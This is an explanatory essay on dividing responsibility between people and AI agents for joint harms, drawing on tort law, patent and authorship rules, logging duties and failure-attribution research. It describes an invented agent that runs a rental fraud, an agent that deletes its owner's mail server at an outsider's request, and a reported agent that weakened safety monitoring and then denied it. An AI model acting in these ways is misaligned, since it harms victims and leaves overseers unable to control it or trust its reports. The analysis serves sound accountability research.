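# Assigning responsibility for outcomes produced jointly by humans and AI systems

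## The problem of dividing responsibility between people and AI systems

When a person and an AI system work together and the result does harm, someone, such as a court, an insurer, an employer or a journal editor, has to decide who is responsible and to what extent. The problem is older than AI, since hospitals, factories and research groups have always produced results that no single member could have produced alone. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as a browser or a payment service, with limited human direction of each step. Agents make the problem harder because they can choose the action that does the damage but have no money of their own to pay for it. Three existing sets of rules are relevant: patent law's rules on who counts as an inventor, science's rules on who counts as an author, and the rules on causation in tort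 law, which covers compensation for injuries.

In a hypothetical case, a woman subscribes to an AI agent, gives it an email address and a payment account, and tells it to make money without saying how. Over a weekend, the agent advertises flats that do not exist and collects an $800 deposit from each of nine people. She does not look at any of this until Monday, when the payment company freezes her account with $7,200 in it. The company that built the agent had not built in a check to stop it from offering to rent out things its user did not own.

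Who is responsible? The word has at least five meanings here, and they give different answers.

One meaning of responsibility is having caused the loss. The agent's adverts, the woman's instruction and the missing check all caused it, because without any one of them the nine people would have kept their money. Causing harm doesn't imply blame, since even a loose roof tile can do it. Being at fault is narrower because it requires intention, recklessness or carelessness. The woman looks careless because she gave the agent access to a payment account, told it only to make money, and didn't monitor it. The company also looks careless if it knew that its agents sometimes break the law to achieve a goal.

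Owing compensation is different from both. The woman may have to return the $7,200 even if she is blameless, because it is not hers, and product liability law makes manufacturers pay for some injuries without proof of carelessness. The duty to explain what happened falls on whoever has the information. The company keeps the record of what the agent did, and it may owe the nine people an account of the weekend even if a court later clears it of fault. Responsibility can also mean deserving credit, which is easy to forget in a fraud case. Suppose the agent had instead found some underpriced furniture and resold it lawfully at a profit. The woman would have contributed exactly what she contributed to the fraud, and it would be fair to ask whether the profit was her achievement.

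Philosophers writing about AI do not always mean the same thing by "responsibility." *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that Solum and Sparrow are mainly concerned with whether AI systems can deserve punishment, while Kiener is concerned with the obligation to explain and justify conduct. Some of the disagreement described below comes from this difference in meaning.

### The parties

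The operator is the person or organisation that gives an agent its task and runs it. In the invented case, the woman is the operator. The developer is whoever built the model or the agent software. A deployer is an organisation that offers an AI system to others or uses it in its own business. If the woman had found the agent inside her bank's app, the bank would have been a deployer.

New York City deployed MyCity, a chatbot meant to guide residents through the rules on running a business. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) recounts that the chatbot told business owners they could lawfully take a cut of workers' tips and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment, answers that nobody at City Hall had written.

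European law already assigns duties to deployers and developers. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to use them as instructed and to assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whom the Act calls providers, must assess and reduce systemic risks. The revised Product Liability Directive treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. *The Conscience Fallacy* supports tracing the action along this chain, but argues that the chain stops too early, before it reaches the many people whose decisions shaped the model's judgment.

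Responsibility can involve more parties than the developer, the user and the agent. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal proposal for tracing culpability, starts with those three but says that others will probably have to be added where thousands of agents interact on one platform, beginning with the platform's operator. Outsiders can matter too. In one case in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone else asked it to.

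### The responsibility gap

Despite the many candidates, Andreas Matthias concluded in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for what machines that learn do. His paper gave the debate its name.

Matthias argues that responsibility requires control. A person is rightly responsible for an outcome only if she knew the particular facts surrounding her action and could freely choose among suitable alternatives based on them. With ordinary machines, control passes from manufacturer to operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. The operator accepts responsibility by using the machine on those terms. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down his house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

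Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since leaving the factory. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, requires the maker to permit mistakes. The operator also lacks enough control when the machine has more information than she has or acts faster than she can follow. Matthias largely takes for granted that the machine itself is not an appropriate target of blame. If no person has enough control either, then nobody is responsible. Matthias thinks it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, so he expects this gap in responsibility to widen.

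Unlike the lift in Matthias's example, an agent built on a language model need not keep learning while it runs. This hardly weakens his argument, because he also relied on the fact that nobody can read a neural network's behaviour from its weights and its makers can only infer it from tests. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies his point to agents, arguing that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an agent does.

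Complete control is too strict a requirement, since people are held responsible for what their employees and dogs do without having it. Matthias required only sufficient control, but in his view knowing how often a machine errs is not enough, because a statistic cannot rule out a particular error. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument. A driver who reads messages at the wheel is at fault for hitting a pedestrian even though she could not predict which one she would hit. Similarly, the company in the invented case could have predicted that some agents with orders to make money would cheat someone, even if it could not have predicted the imaginary flats. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of their dangers.

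He also chose to treat moral and legal responsibility together, including liability. The control condition is plausible for fault, but much less so for the duty to explain or for compensation, which the law sometimes demands from people who controlled very little. So even if the argument succeeds, it establishes only a gap in fault and leaves open who should pay.

### Replies to the gap

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that no such gap exists. He therefore opposes both the pessimists who want a moratorium on AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning as a dilemma. If responsibility for what the machine did traces back to some human, there is no gap. If it traces back to no human, and machines cannot fittingly be blamed, then the demand for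 a culprit was misplaced and nothing is missing. Matthias himself accepts something similar for a technician who loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, where nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

The dilemma is a good argument against the idea that someone must always be to blame, but it offers little to nine people who want their deposits back. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* reports that many ethicists find it unpalatable to call such harms misfortunes for which nobody is responsible, because victims would then have no moral right to compensation. But this worry also conflates fault with compensation, since victims can have a right to compensation even if nobody is found to be at fault.

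Tigard suggests, more controversially, that some machines might properly bear some kinds of responsibility. Christian List, whose work Danaher also describes, compares certain AI systems to group agents such as organisations, which can themselves be morally and legally responsible.

Other philosophers, including Floridi, Sanders and Coeckelbergh, advocate frameworks that do not reserve responsibility for humans. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Noh supports such frameworks with evidence that laypeople distribute responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems. This evidence does not establish how laypeople should assign responsibility, and other experiments find that they readily single out humans. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* found that people in the United States, Japan and Germany were willing to hold human agents responsible for harm that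 AI systems caused while those agents were in charge. Someone who believes in the responsibility gap can accept that finding but interpret it as a tendency to blame innocent people.

*Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes a rule for cases where no one seems responsible for a bad outcome. It would allocate responsibility according to people's prior control and their expectation of personal benefit. The woman chose to start the agent and hoped to profit from it, so she clearly meets both criteria. The company, which built the agent and collects her subscription, probably does too. The rule must then determine how much responsibility each of them bears.

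Responsibility seems to be shared in most realistic cases. *Agents of Chaos* warns of outcomes for which "no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility", which is compatible with several people each being partly responsible. The practical difficulty is deciding which contributions count, and for how much.

### Tests made for credit

Patent offices and scientific journals regularly face a similar problem when they assign credit. Fifty people may work on a new drug whose patent names only three inventors. The rule for choosing those three must specify what kind of contribution counts and how large it must be, and it must exclude people who supplied only money, equipment or routine labour. Anyone judging a joint harm has to make the same distinctions. Credit rules have already been applied to AI systems. *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues,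 2023) notes that a language model can arguably meet two of the four authorship criteria that medical journal editors recommend, but cannot meet the one that requires an author to be accountable for the work.

The conception test comes from patent law, where an inventor is a person who formed in the mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. For a harm, the equivalent question is who conceived the harmful act, rather than who carried it out or paid for it.

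Authorship rules in science set out what someone must contribute to be named as an author, and they require each author to answer for the work. A contributor role taxonomy is a fixed list of kinds of work that lets a paper state who did what. Applying both to an AI agent's work would name each party's part before anyone judges it.

In tort law, a contribution is a factual cause if it made a difference to whether the harm happened. A second test, scope of liability (also called proximate cause), determines which of those causes should carry liability. Lawyers developed these tests for harm, so the tests need the least adapting, but a great many contributors meet the test for factual cause, including the woman and the company.

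Each of these tests requires a record of who contributed what, but the record does not replace the tests. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that such a record cannot show whether a contribution was legitimate, or who is responsible when a judgment shaped by AI causes harm.

### How credit differs from blame

People claim credit and avoid blame, which affects the evidence they offer about their own contributions. Two scientists disputing authorship will each bring out notebooks to show how much they did, while a person and a company facing blame for the same harm will each bring out whatever shows how little they did. The same kind of record therefore needs to be checked for overstated contributions when credit is at stake and for understated ones when blame is. Nyholm (2025) argues that any account of responsibility gaps has to allow for this difference in motives, and for the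 difference between what makes someone praiseworthy and what makes them blameworthy.

People do not always shift responsibility onto AI systems. In the experiments in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI system than to one whose teammate was another human, even when they were that human themselves. The researchers attribute this to participants seeing the AI system as having little autonomy. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise cites research in which human operators took the blame for failures and shared the credit for successes. However, study participants do not have to pay damages, and a defendant in a lawsuit has more reason to shift the blame.

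Credit also usually depends on meeting a threshold, so a person either is an inventor or is not. Damages can be divided, and a court can make one party pay 30% of a loss and another pay 70%. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) divides responsibility very finely, giving each party a number between 0 and 1 for each harm along each of several dimensions. Moral blame does not divide so easily, since two burglars who rob a house together do not each deserve half the blame for it.

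Blame has a lower threshold than credit. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that a person must put in some effort, show some talent or make some sacrifice to deserve credit for a good outcome, while carelessness can be enough to deserve blame for a bad one. Using an AI system reduces the effort a person puts in but does not reduce their carelessness.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to rate, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame a person named Robin deserved for a blog post. Robin writes the post unaided, with a standard language model, or with a model trained further on Robin's own earlier writing, then skims it and publishes it. The post turns out to be either useful or full of harmful disinformation.

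| Country | Change in credit, standard model against no model | Change in blame, standard model against no model |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | +11.4 |
| United States | −24.7 | +5.5 (not significant) |
| China | −11.8 | −3.1 (not significant) |

Earp and colleagues lost the Singapore figures for unaided writing because of a programming error. In the other three countries, help from a standard model reduced credit but did not significantly reduce blame in any of them. The personalised model restored credit to a level not significantly different from that for unaided work, apparently because participants saw Robin's past effort in it.

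The woman who typed "make money" may therefore have done far too little to deserve credit for a profit but enough to deserve blame for a fraud. Even if a test borrowed from patents or authorship shows that she is not an inventor or an author, she could still be at fault. Robin had the post on the screen and chose to publish it, whereas the woman's agent placed its adverts before she had seen any of them. The experiment did not cover this difference.

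## Reconstructing what each party did

A test of responsibility can only be applied to an account of what happened, which should start from the outcome. In the invented rental case, the outcome might be the nine lost deposits or the false adverts, which would have been wrong even if nobody had answered them. If the nine people sue for their money, the outcome is the loss of $7,200 over one weekend, and only the actions that contributed to that loss matter.

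The investigator then looks for the harmful step, which is the action that produced the harm. An agent can take hundreds of actions in a weekend, most of them harmless. The woman's agent might have compared prices, registered with a letting site and answered emails before it advertised a flat that did not exist. Publishing the advert looks like the harmful step, although it could also be asking for the deposits. The choice makes little difference here because the agent did both without anyone's approval. It would matter if the woman had seen the advert on Saturday and then let the agent ask for the money.

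The investigator works backwards from the harmful step to every instruction, permission, design choice, output and approval that led to it. In the rental case, nobody gave any approval, but the investigator would find the woman's instruction, the access she gave the agent and the company's decision to release it without a check on ownership. The agent's own earlier outputs, such as notes on which flats rent quickly, may explain how it arrived at the idea. Records of the weekend will not contain all the evidence. For example, only the company's design documents and test results could show whether its engineers had considered an ownership check. Yao's questions, described later, are useful for the separate task of classifying the harmful step.

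### What an interaction log must contain

An interaction log is a time-stamped record of instructions, outputs, tool calls and approvals. A tool call is an agent's request to other software, such as a payment service.

Research on debugging offers a good starting list of what to record. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of three agent systems. For every run, they recorded the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design. For every step, they recorded which agent acted, all the input it received and what it produced, along with the request and result of any tool use.

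Inputs are easy to leave out of a record, but failures are harder to trace without them. An automated investigator tested by Chen and colleagues found the right step in 30% of failures when it had the full record, but in only 17% when they removed the inputs and the description of the system. They also examined 184 failures in an older collection whose logs contain only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of them. People harmed by an agent usually see only its outputs too. The nine would-be tenants have the advert and some emails, but they cannot see what the woman typed or what the agent read.

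A log used to decide responsibility should include details that a debugging log can omit, such as who gave each instruction, which version of the model received it, when each permission began and what it covered. It should also preserve what was on the screen when someone approved an action, because a click on "yes" means little without that context. Approving "publish listing?" without seeing the text of the advert is quite different from approving it after reading the text.

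In the rental case, the company that built the agent controls almost all of this record and is also a potential defendant. The woman may be able to see her own messages and a summary of the agent's work. The letting site has the adverts and the payment company has records of the transfers, which can confirm parts of what happened but not why the agent acted as it did.

Investigators need a log because an agent's account of its own conduct can be false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. The log should therefore come from separate software that records the traffic between the agent, the model and the tools, as Chen and colleagues' did. It should include the agent's later statements about its work as outputs, and an investigator should check them against the other entries.

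### Duties to keep logs, and what follows if they are missing

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those with certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those that are part of products EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The requirement takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act to postpone the original dates, and *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* sets out the legislature's reasons.

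Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. For most systems it covers, the article does not list the events to record. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and which people verified the result. Recording who verified the result is the closest the article comes to requiring a record of human approval.

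Article 26 of the same Act requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. People often have several years to bring a claim, so the logs could be deleted before a lawsuit starts. These rules would probably not cover the woman's agent at all, because a general instruction to make money is not one of the sensitive uses.

In US federal courts, a missing log may fall under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies when a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence for a lawsuit and nobody can restore or replace it. The judge can take measures to cure the disadvantage to the other side, but can presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. The rule is little help against a company that never recorded anything.

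The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is stricter. If an injured person presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to, the court must presume that the product was defective. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, so it would not help people who lost only money, such as the nine who paid deposits.

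A reasonable rule would be that a missing log counts against whoever could and should have kept it, but only on the points the log would have settled. If the company cannot produce a record of the weekend, a court could presume that the agent published the adverts without asking the woman. It should not presume that she was careful in giving the agent a payment account, because the log would not have settled that. One drawback is that the rule encourages companies to keep full logs, which contain private messages from people who never agreed to deal with an agent. This seems to be a reason to limit who can read the logs and how long companies keep them, rather than to let companies benefit from having none.

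### Automated failure attribution

Even a complete log can be hard to read, especially when several agents divide a task and pass results to one another. An early mistake may look harmless until another agent relies on it 40 steps later. Researchers call finding the agent and the step that caused a failure "failure attribution", and they have tried to automate it with language models.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and the logs from those systems have at most 10 steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a system with five hand-designed agents, and have up to 130 steps.

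In the benchmark, an agent's mistake at a given step is a "decisive error" if the run failed but would have succeeded had someone corrected that mistake and the later steps adjusted accordingly. If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause of the failure. Three experts applied the definition by reading the logs and judging what would have happened, without replaying the runs. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers, and they discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

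Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent most often when it read the whole log at once, in 53.5% of cases. It found the right step most often when it read one step at a time, but only in 14.2% of cases. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have found the step in about 11.6%. On the longest logs, GPT-4o almost never found the step.

Results have improved a good deal since then, partly because language models have improved. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked recent models to find the step, and Claude Opus 5 did so in about half of the short logs and a third of the long ones. Other researchers have changed what the model reads:

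- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a filter on successful runs so that it learned what normal steps look like. It passes the most unusual fifth of the steps, together with their neighbours, to a language model.
- Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, traced how a mistake spread from step to step. They then asked a model which of at most four candidate steps would have rescued the run if someone had repaired it.
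- Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, started from the final result and followed the handovers between agents backwards, leaving out unrelated work and repeated text.

| Method | Source | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads one step at a time | Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | Zheng and colleagues | 50.8% | 35.7% |
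| Filter for unusual steps | Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 58.7% | 31.0% |
| Tracing how errors spread | Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Following handovers backwards | Luo and colleagues | 54.8% | 29.3% |

These figures are only roughly comparable. For instance, Luo and colleagues gave their method the correct answer to each question, while Liao and colleagues did not. Across short and long logs together, the filter did best, identifying the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report 81.0% and 63.3% for a model they trained for the task, but they used a different set of failures. Long logs remain a problem. On 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps, the method of Luo and colleagues found the exact step in at most 23.6% of cases.

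Further improvement may be possible. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small models as the models read the logs. When asked directly, one model found the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while a classifier using its activations found it in 47.6%. The model's activations apparently contained much more information about the failure than its answers did.

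A method that is wrong half the time can suggest where to look, but it should not decide who is responsible in a lawsuit. For a single serious harm, an expert can read the log instead, which is fairly quick. The three Who&When experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure. Automation is more useful to a company with thousands of failures to sort through.

The benchmarks may also make finding a harmful step look harder than it usually is. Their failures are mostly wrong answers, which can come from a subtle reasoning mistake or a misread web page. Advertising a flat that does not exist is a visible action with an obvious victim, and an investigator could find it by searching the log for published adverts. The benchmarks also do not measure responsibility among people. Every possible answer is an AI component, so even a perfect score would not help a court choose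 between the woman and the company.

The choice of definition also affects who gets the blame. Who&When selects the earliest decisive error, while Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the checker, whereas Who&When could attribute it to the agent that invented the fact. When people work with AI systems, the checker is often a person, so Chen and colleagues' definition would tend to move responsibility from the AI system that made the mistake to the human who failed to notice it. That may be right if the person had the time and information to check properly, but it is a judgment about duties that cannot be justified from the log alone.

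Naming a single step can also hide other contributors. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that failures in complex tasks often arise from several compounding errors, and it looks for a set of contributing steps instead. Suppose two agents each make a mistake that would have ruined the task by itself. Under the Who&When definition, correcting the first mistake also corrects the later steps, so the run succeeds and the first mistake counts as decisive. If only the second mistake is corrected, the run still fails, so the benchmark attributes the failure to the first agent alone.

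### The argument that contributions cannot be separated

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that, for much of the work people now do with AI agents, no one could say who contributed what, however good the log. Research on failure attribution assumes that a good enough log would make this possible.

Mukherjee and Chang start their argument from how agents behave. An agent's choices are partly random, and small differences early in a task can lead to very different results. The agent responds to each message based on the whole conversation, and it picks up the user's preferences without being told them. The user, meanwhile, adapts to what the agent produces. After enough rounds, an idea in the agent's output may come from the user's earlier hints, and an instruction from the user may come from something the agent wrote. In one of their examples, an agent is writing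 a report for a legal scholar who has often asked about comparative constitutional law, and it adds foreign cases that nobody requested. It is hard to say whether adding them was the scholar's idea or the agent's.

They think better logs would not answer the question, because a log records the sequence of inputs and outputs but not the process inside the model that turned the scholar's feedback into a new idea. They contrast this with a simple image generator, where the person writes prompts and chooses among the pictures, so the two roles remain distinct.

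Legal rules that depend on the origin of a contribution then either fail when nobody can find the origin or need a preliminary test of whether the contributions are separable, which would be just as hard to apply. Mukherjee and Chang therefore propose "functional equivalence", under which the law should treat human and AI contributions as equivalent when it allocates rights and liability if reasonable record-keeping still leaves the origin unclear. They present this as a practical default and do not claim that AI systems are morally equal to people. An earlier version, *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025), suggested only that the law may need such a rule. By January 2026 they argued that no other principle would keep the law stable.

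The proposal varies by area of law. In copyright, the person who directed the work would be presumed to own all of it if they kept records of the process and certified that they had reviewed the result. In patent law, the people who directed the AI system's work, verified the result and put the invention into practice would count as the inventors, even if the AI system supplied the crucial idea. For harms, liability would depend on who controlled the risk in advance through design and deployment. In dangerous fields, developers and the organisations that use their systems could be liable without proof of fault, but those that followed good practice in testing and monitoring would owe less. For common but less serious harms, a compensation fund could pay victims without inquiring into fault, as the US scheme for vaccine injuries does.

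Mukherjee and Chang are right about what a log can show. Suppose the woman had spent the previous month asking her agent how much landlords earn, and on Saturday it decided to advertise flats. A complete log would show every question and advert in order, but it would still be unclear whether the rental idea was hers.

But the nine people do not need to know whose idea it was. Their loss came from one identifiable step, the publication of adverts for flats that did not exist. The log would show that the agent published them, that the woman had given it the means to collect the money, and that nobody reviewed the adverts. A court could consider from those facts whether she and the company had been careless. Carelessness depends mainly on what people did and what they should have foreseen, so the origin of an idea matters less for harm than for authorship and inventorship, where the rules reward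 people for having ideas.

Origin matters more if the woman is accused of intending the fraud. Even then, the main evidence would be her own words, which the log would preserve. If she had written "nobody checks whether the flat is real", a court would not need to work out how the model processed the remark.

The argument is more persuasive when a harm builds up gradually. Mukherjee and Chang describe an agent that screens job applicants and becomes discriminatory as it adapts. The bias might come from its training data, the employer's settings or the agent's own adaptation, and it may not have begun at any single step. But they note that US anti-discrimination law can hold an employer liable for a selection tool with a discriminatory effect, even if another company built it. A rejected applicant who relies on that law does not have to prove where the bias came from, so the employer can be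 liable even when the contributions cannot be separated.

Under functional equivalence, the law treats the agent's fraud as though a human had committed it, but it still has to decide whether that human is the woman or the company. Mukherjee and Chang answer this by asking who controlled the risk, and a court could ask that without accepting that the contributions are inseparable. It would also need records of who designed the agent, who chose its permissions and who was supposed to monitor it.

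Functional equivalence may not be the only workable principle. Mukherjee and Chang themselves describe a more conservative alternative, which they develop in *Operational Agency*. This approach examines an AI system's goals, predictive abilities and safety features as evidence of human fault. They also reject proportional shares, arguing that nobody can observe the relative size of each contribution, but then recommend statistical research to estimate it. If such estimates become good enough for courts to use, fewer cases will need the default.

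The default could also reward bad record-keeping if it applied whenever the origin of a contribution was unclear, since a company could then benefit from keeping no log. Mukherjee and Chang guard against this in copyright by requiring people who want the presumption of authorship to keep records. The same condition should apply to liability, so a company that cannot produce a log could not claim the reduction for good practice.

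## Listing the contributors by role

A complete log of the woman's weekend would have hundreds of entries. A court or an insurer needs a shorter statement of which party did which part of the work. Scientists have written such statements for decades, because a paper with 20 names raises a similar difficulty. They use an authorship rule and a list of contributor roles.

### The authorship rule

The most influential authorship rule comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

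1. "substantial contributions to the conception or design of the work", or to "the acquisition, analysis, or interpretation of data for the work"
2. "drafting the work or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content"
3. "final approval of the version to be published"
4. "agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work", which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity

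ICMJE's four criteria for authorship include two kinds of work, contributing and drafting, and two commitments, approving the paper and agreeing to be accountable for it. An author must meet all four, which rules out a technician who collected all the data but will not answer for the paper, and a department head who would answer for it but did none of the research. Raising the money, providing general supervision or correcting the language is not enough either, though ICMJE wants the paper to acknowledge people who did these things.

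ICMJE also forbids a senior researcher from keeping a junior colleague off the paper by never showing her the draft, because anyone who meets the contribution criterion must have the chance to meet the others. If the researchers cannot agree on who qualifies, their institution investigates, not the journal editor.

ICMJE expects each author to answer for their own part of the work, to know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, and to have confidence in the integrity of those contributions.

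Under this rule, the rental fraud has no author. The agent chose the scheme and wrote the adverts, but it cannot be accountable for them. The woman set a goal but did not write or approve anything, and the company did not know that the adverts existed. A journal would decline to publish a paper with no qualifying author, but the fraud has already happened. A rule of this kind therefore helps with harms only if someone agrees to be accountable before the agent starts work.

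### Guarantors

Rennie, Yank and Emanuel thought the idea of an author no longer suited research by large teams. In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), they proposed that journals replace authors with contributors and publish what each contributor did. Some contributors would also be guarantors, meaning they had contributed substantially, made an additional effort to ensure the integrity of the whole project, and were prepared to answer for all of it before and after publication.

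Advocates of listing contributors by role argued that readers cannot assign credit or blame from a list of names alone. A statistician on a genetics paper also can hardly vouch honestly for laboratory work she has never seen. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors kept the word "author" and asks every author to accept accountability for the whole paper. Some medical journals, including the *BMJ*, also ask for a guarantor.

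The guarantor seems the better model for work that people do with AI agents. It lets an agent be a contributor without anyone pretending that the agent can answer for the result, and under the proposal the person who promises to answer for the result must also check it. If the woman had needed to name a guarantor before her agent could take payments, that person would have had a reason to read the adverts on Saturday. But a guarantor must be able to keep up with the work, and one person who can check a 12-page paper probably can't check an agent that takes 300 actions an hour.

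### Why journals do not accept AI systems as authors

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, addressed AI authorship in February 2023, less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. According to COPE (2023), AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Since they are not legal entities, they also cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. COPE holds the human authors fully responsible for the paper, including any part that an AI tool produced.

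ICMJE likewise excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. In January 2026, it added a longer section on AI to its recommendations (ICMJE, 2026). It requires authors to disclose their use of AI in the cover letter and, where applicable, in the paper. Help with writing goes in the acknowledgments, and help with data or figures goes in the methods section. Other publishers and universities adopted similar policies. *Scientific Muse and Misuse* (Cohen Ganot, 2025) recounts that a nursing journal listed ChatGPT as a co-author early in 2023 and later published a correction removing it.

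The ICMJE policy works because journals make accountability a condition of publication, and authors who want to publish agree to it. That agreement makes them answerable for the chatbot's mistakes, whether or not they could have foreseen them. ICMJE argues that chatbots cannot be responsible and "therefore" humans are, but this does not follow. Matthias would accept the premise and conclude that nobody is responsible for what the chatbot wrote.

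In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2025) rejects the premise that an author must be able to answer for a paper. Levy agrees with COPE that AI systems cannot do this, but argues that science does not really require it of human authors either. In large collaborations, many authors could not explain or defend most of the paper. Levy thinks journals could drop the requirement, keep it and change their practices substantially, or ask each author to answer only for their own contribution.

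Levy is probably right about how large collaborations work, but this is a bigger problem for assigning credit than for deciding who should answer for a mistake. If a journal listed an AI system as a contributor, readers who found an error would still need a person to write to.

### Contributor roles

The standard list of roles in science is the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT. The American National Standards Institute approved it as a national standard on 14 January 2022, and NISO (2022), the information standards body that developed it, describes its purpose as recording contributions in a consistent and structured way. It has 14 roles:

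- conceptualization, methodology, investigation, formal analysis and validation
- data curation, software, resources and visualization
- writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing it
- supervision, project administration and funding acquisition

One person can have several roles, and several people can share one. According to Dublin Core's description of the standard, a paper can also label each contribution as lead, equal or supporting, but does not have to. Crossref, which registers papers and their metadata, used to allow only one role per contributor. It now accepts several, so software can search for everyone who curated data or wrote code.

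NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* leaves publishers to decide who is an author under their own rules, and adds that the roles can also be used outside journal articles. Separating roles from fault in the same way is useful for harms, because two people who disagree about whether the woman was at fault could still agree that she set the goal and the agent wrote the adverts.

### Recording what AI systems did

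CRediT's roles were designed for people, so several groups have made schemes for recording AI work. Suchikova, Tsybuliak and colleagues (2025) published GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, which lists research tasks, such as searching the literature or translating a text, that people can delegate to AI tools. Authors select the tasks they delegated and name the tool, and the resulting declaration also states that they remain responsible for the whole manuscript. The word "delegation" implies that a person assigned the task, which describes asking for a translation better than it describes an agent deciding for itself to advertise flats.

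IBM's AI Attribution Toolkit produces a short statement for any kind of work. The statement covers how much an AI system contributed, what kind of contribution it made, whether a person reviewed the result, and which model was used. A related study, *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025), surveyed 155 knowledge workers, who consistently gave an AI system less credit than they gave a human partner for an equivalent contribution. Asking people to judge shares directly may therefore not produce a neutral record.

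The Agents4Science conference in October 2025 required every paper to have an AI system as first author, with humans as co-authors, and used AI systems as reviewers. Authors also rated AI involvement in four stages of their work: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. They used a four-level scale from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI.

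Agents4Science, a conference for AI-led research, received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. *Exploring the Use of AI Authors and Reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), written by the organisers, reports that people were more involved in the early stages, such as choosing the hypothesis, than in the later ones. A single percentage for the whole paper would have hidden this. However, the ratings came from people who had chosen to enter such a conference and had an obvious reason to report a lot of AI involvement. AI systems have also become much more capable since then, so the division of work is probably out of date.

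### A list of roles for harms

A similar list for harms needs fewer roles. Six seem to cover most of what people and agents do before a harmful step, and all but approval have a rough equivalent in CRediT. In science, the authorship rule covers approval.

| Role | Nearest equivalent in science | Rental case |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | Conceptualization | The woman |
| Chose the means | Methodology | The agent |
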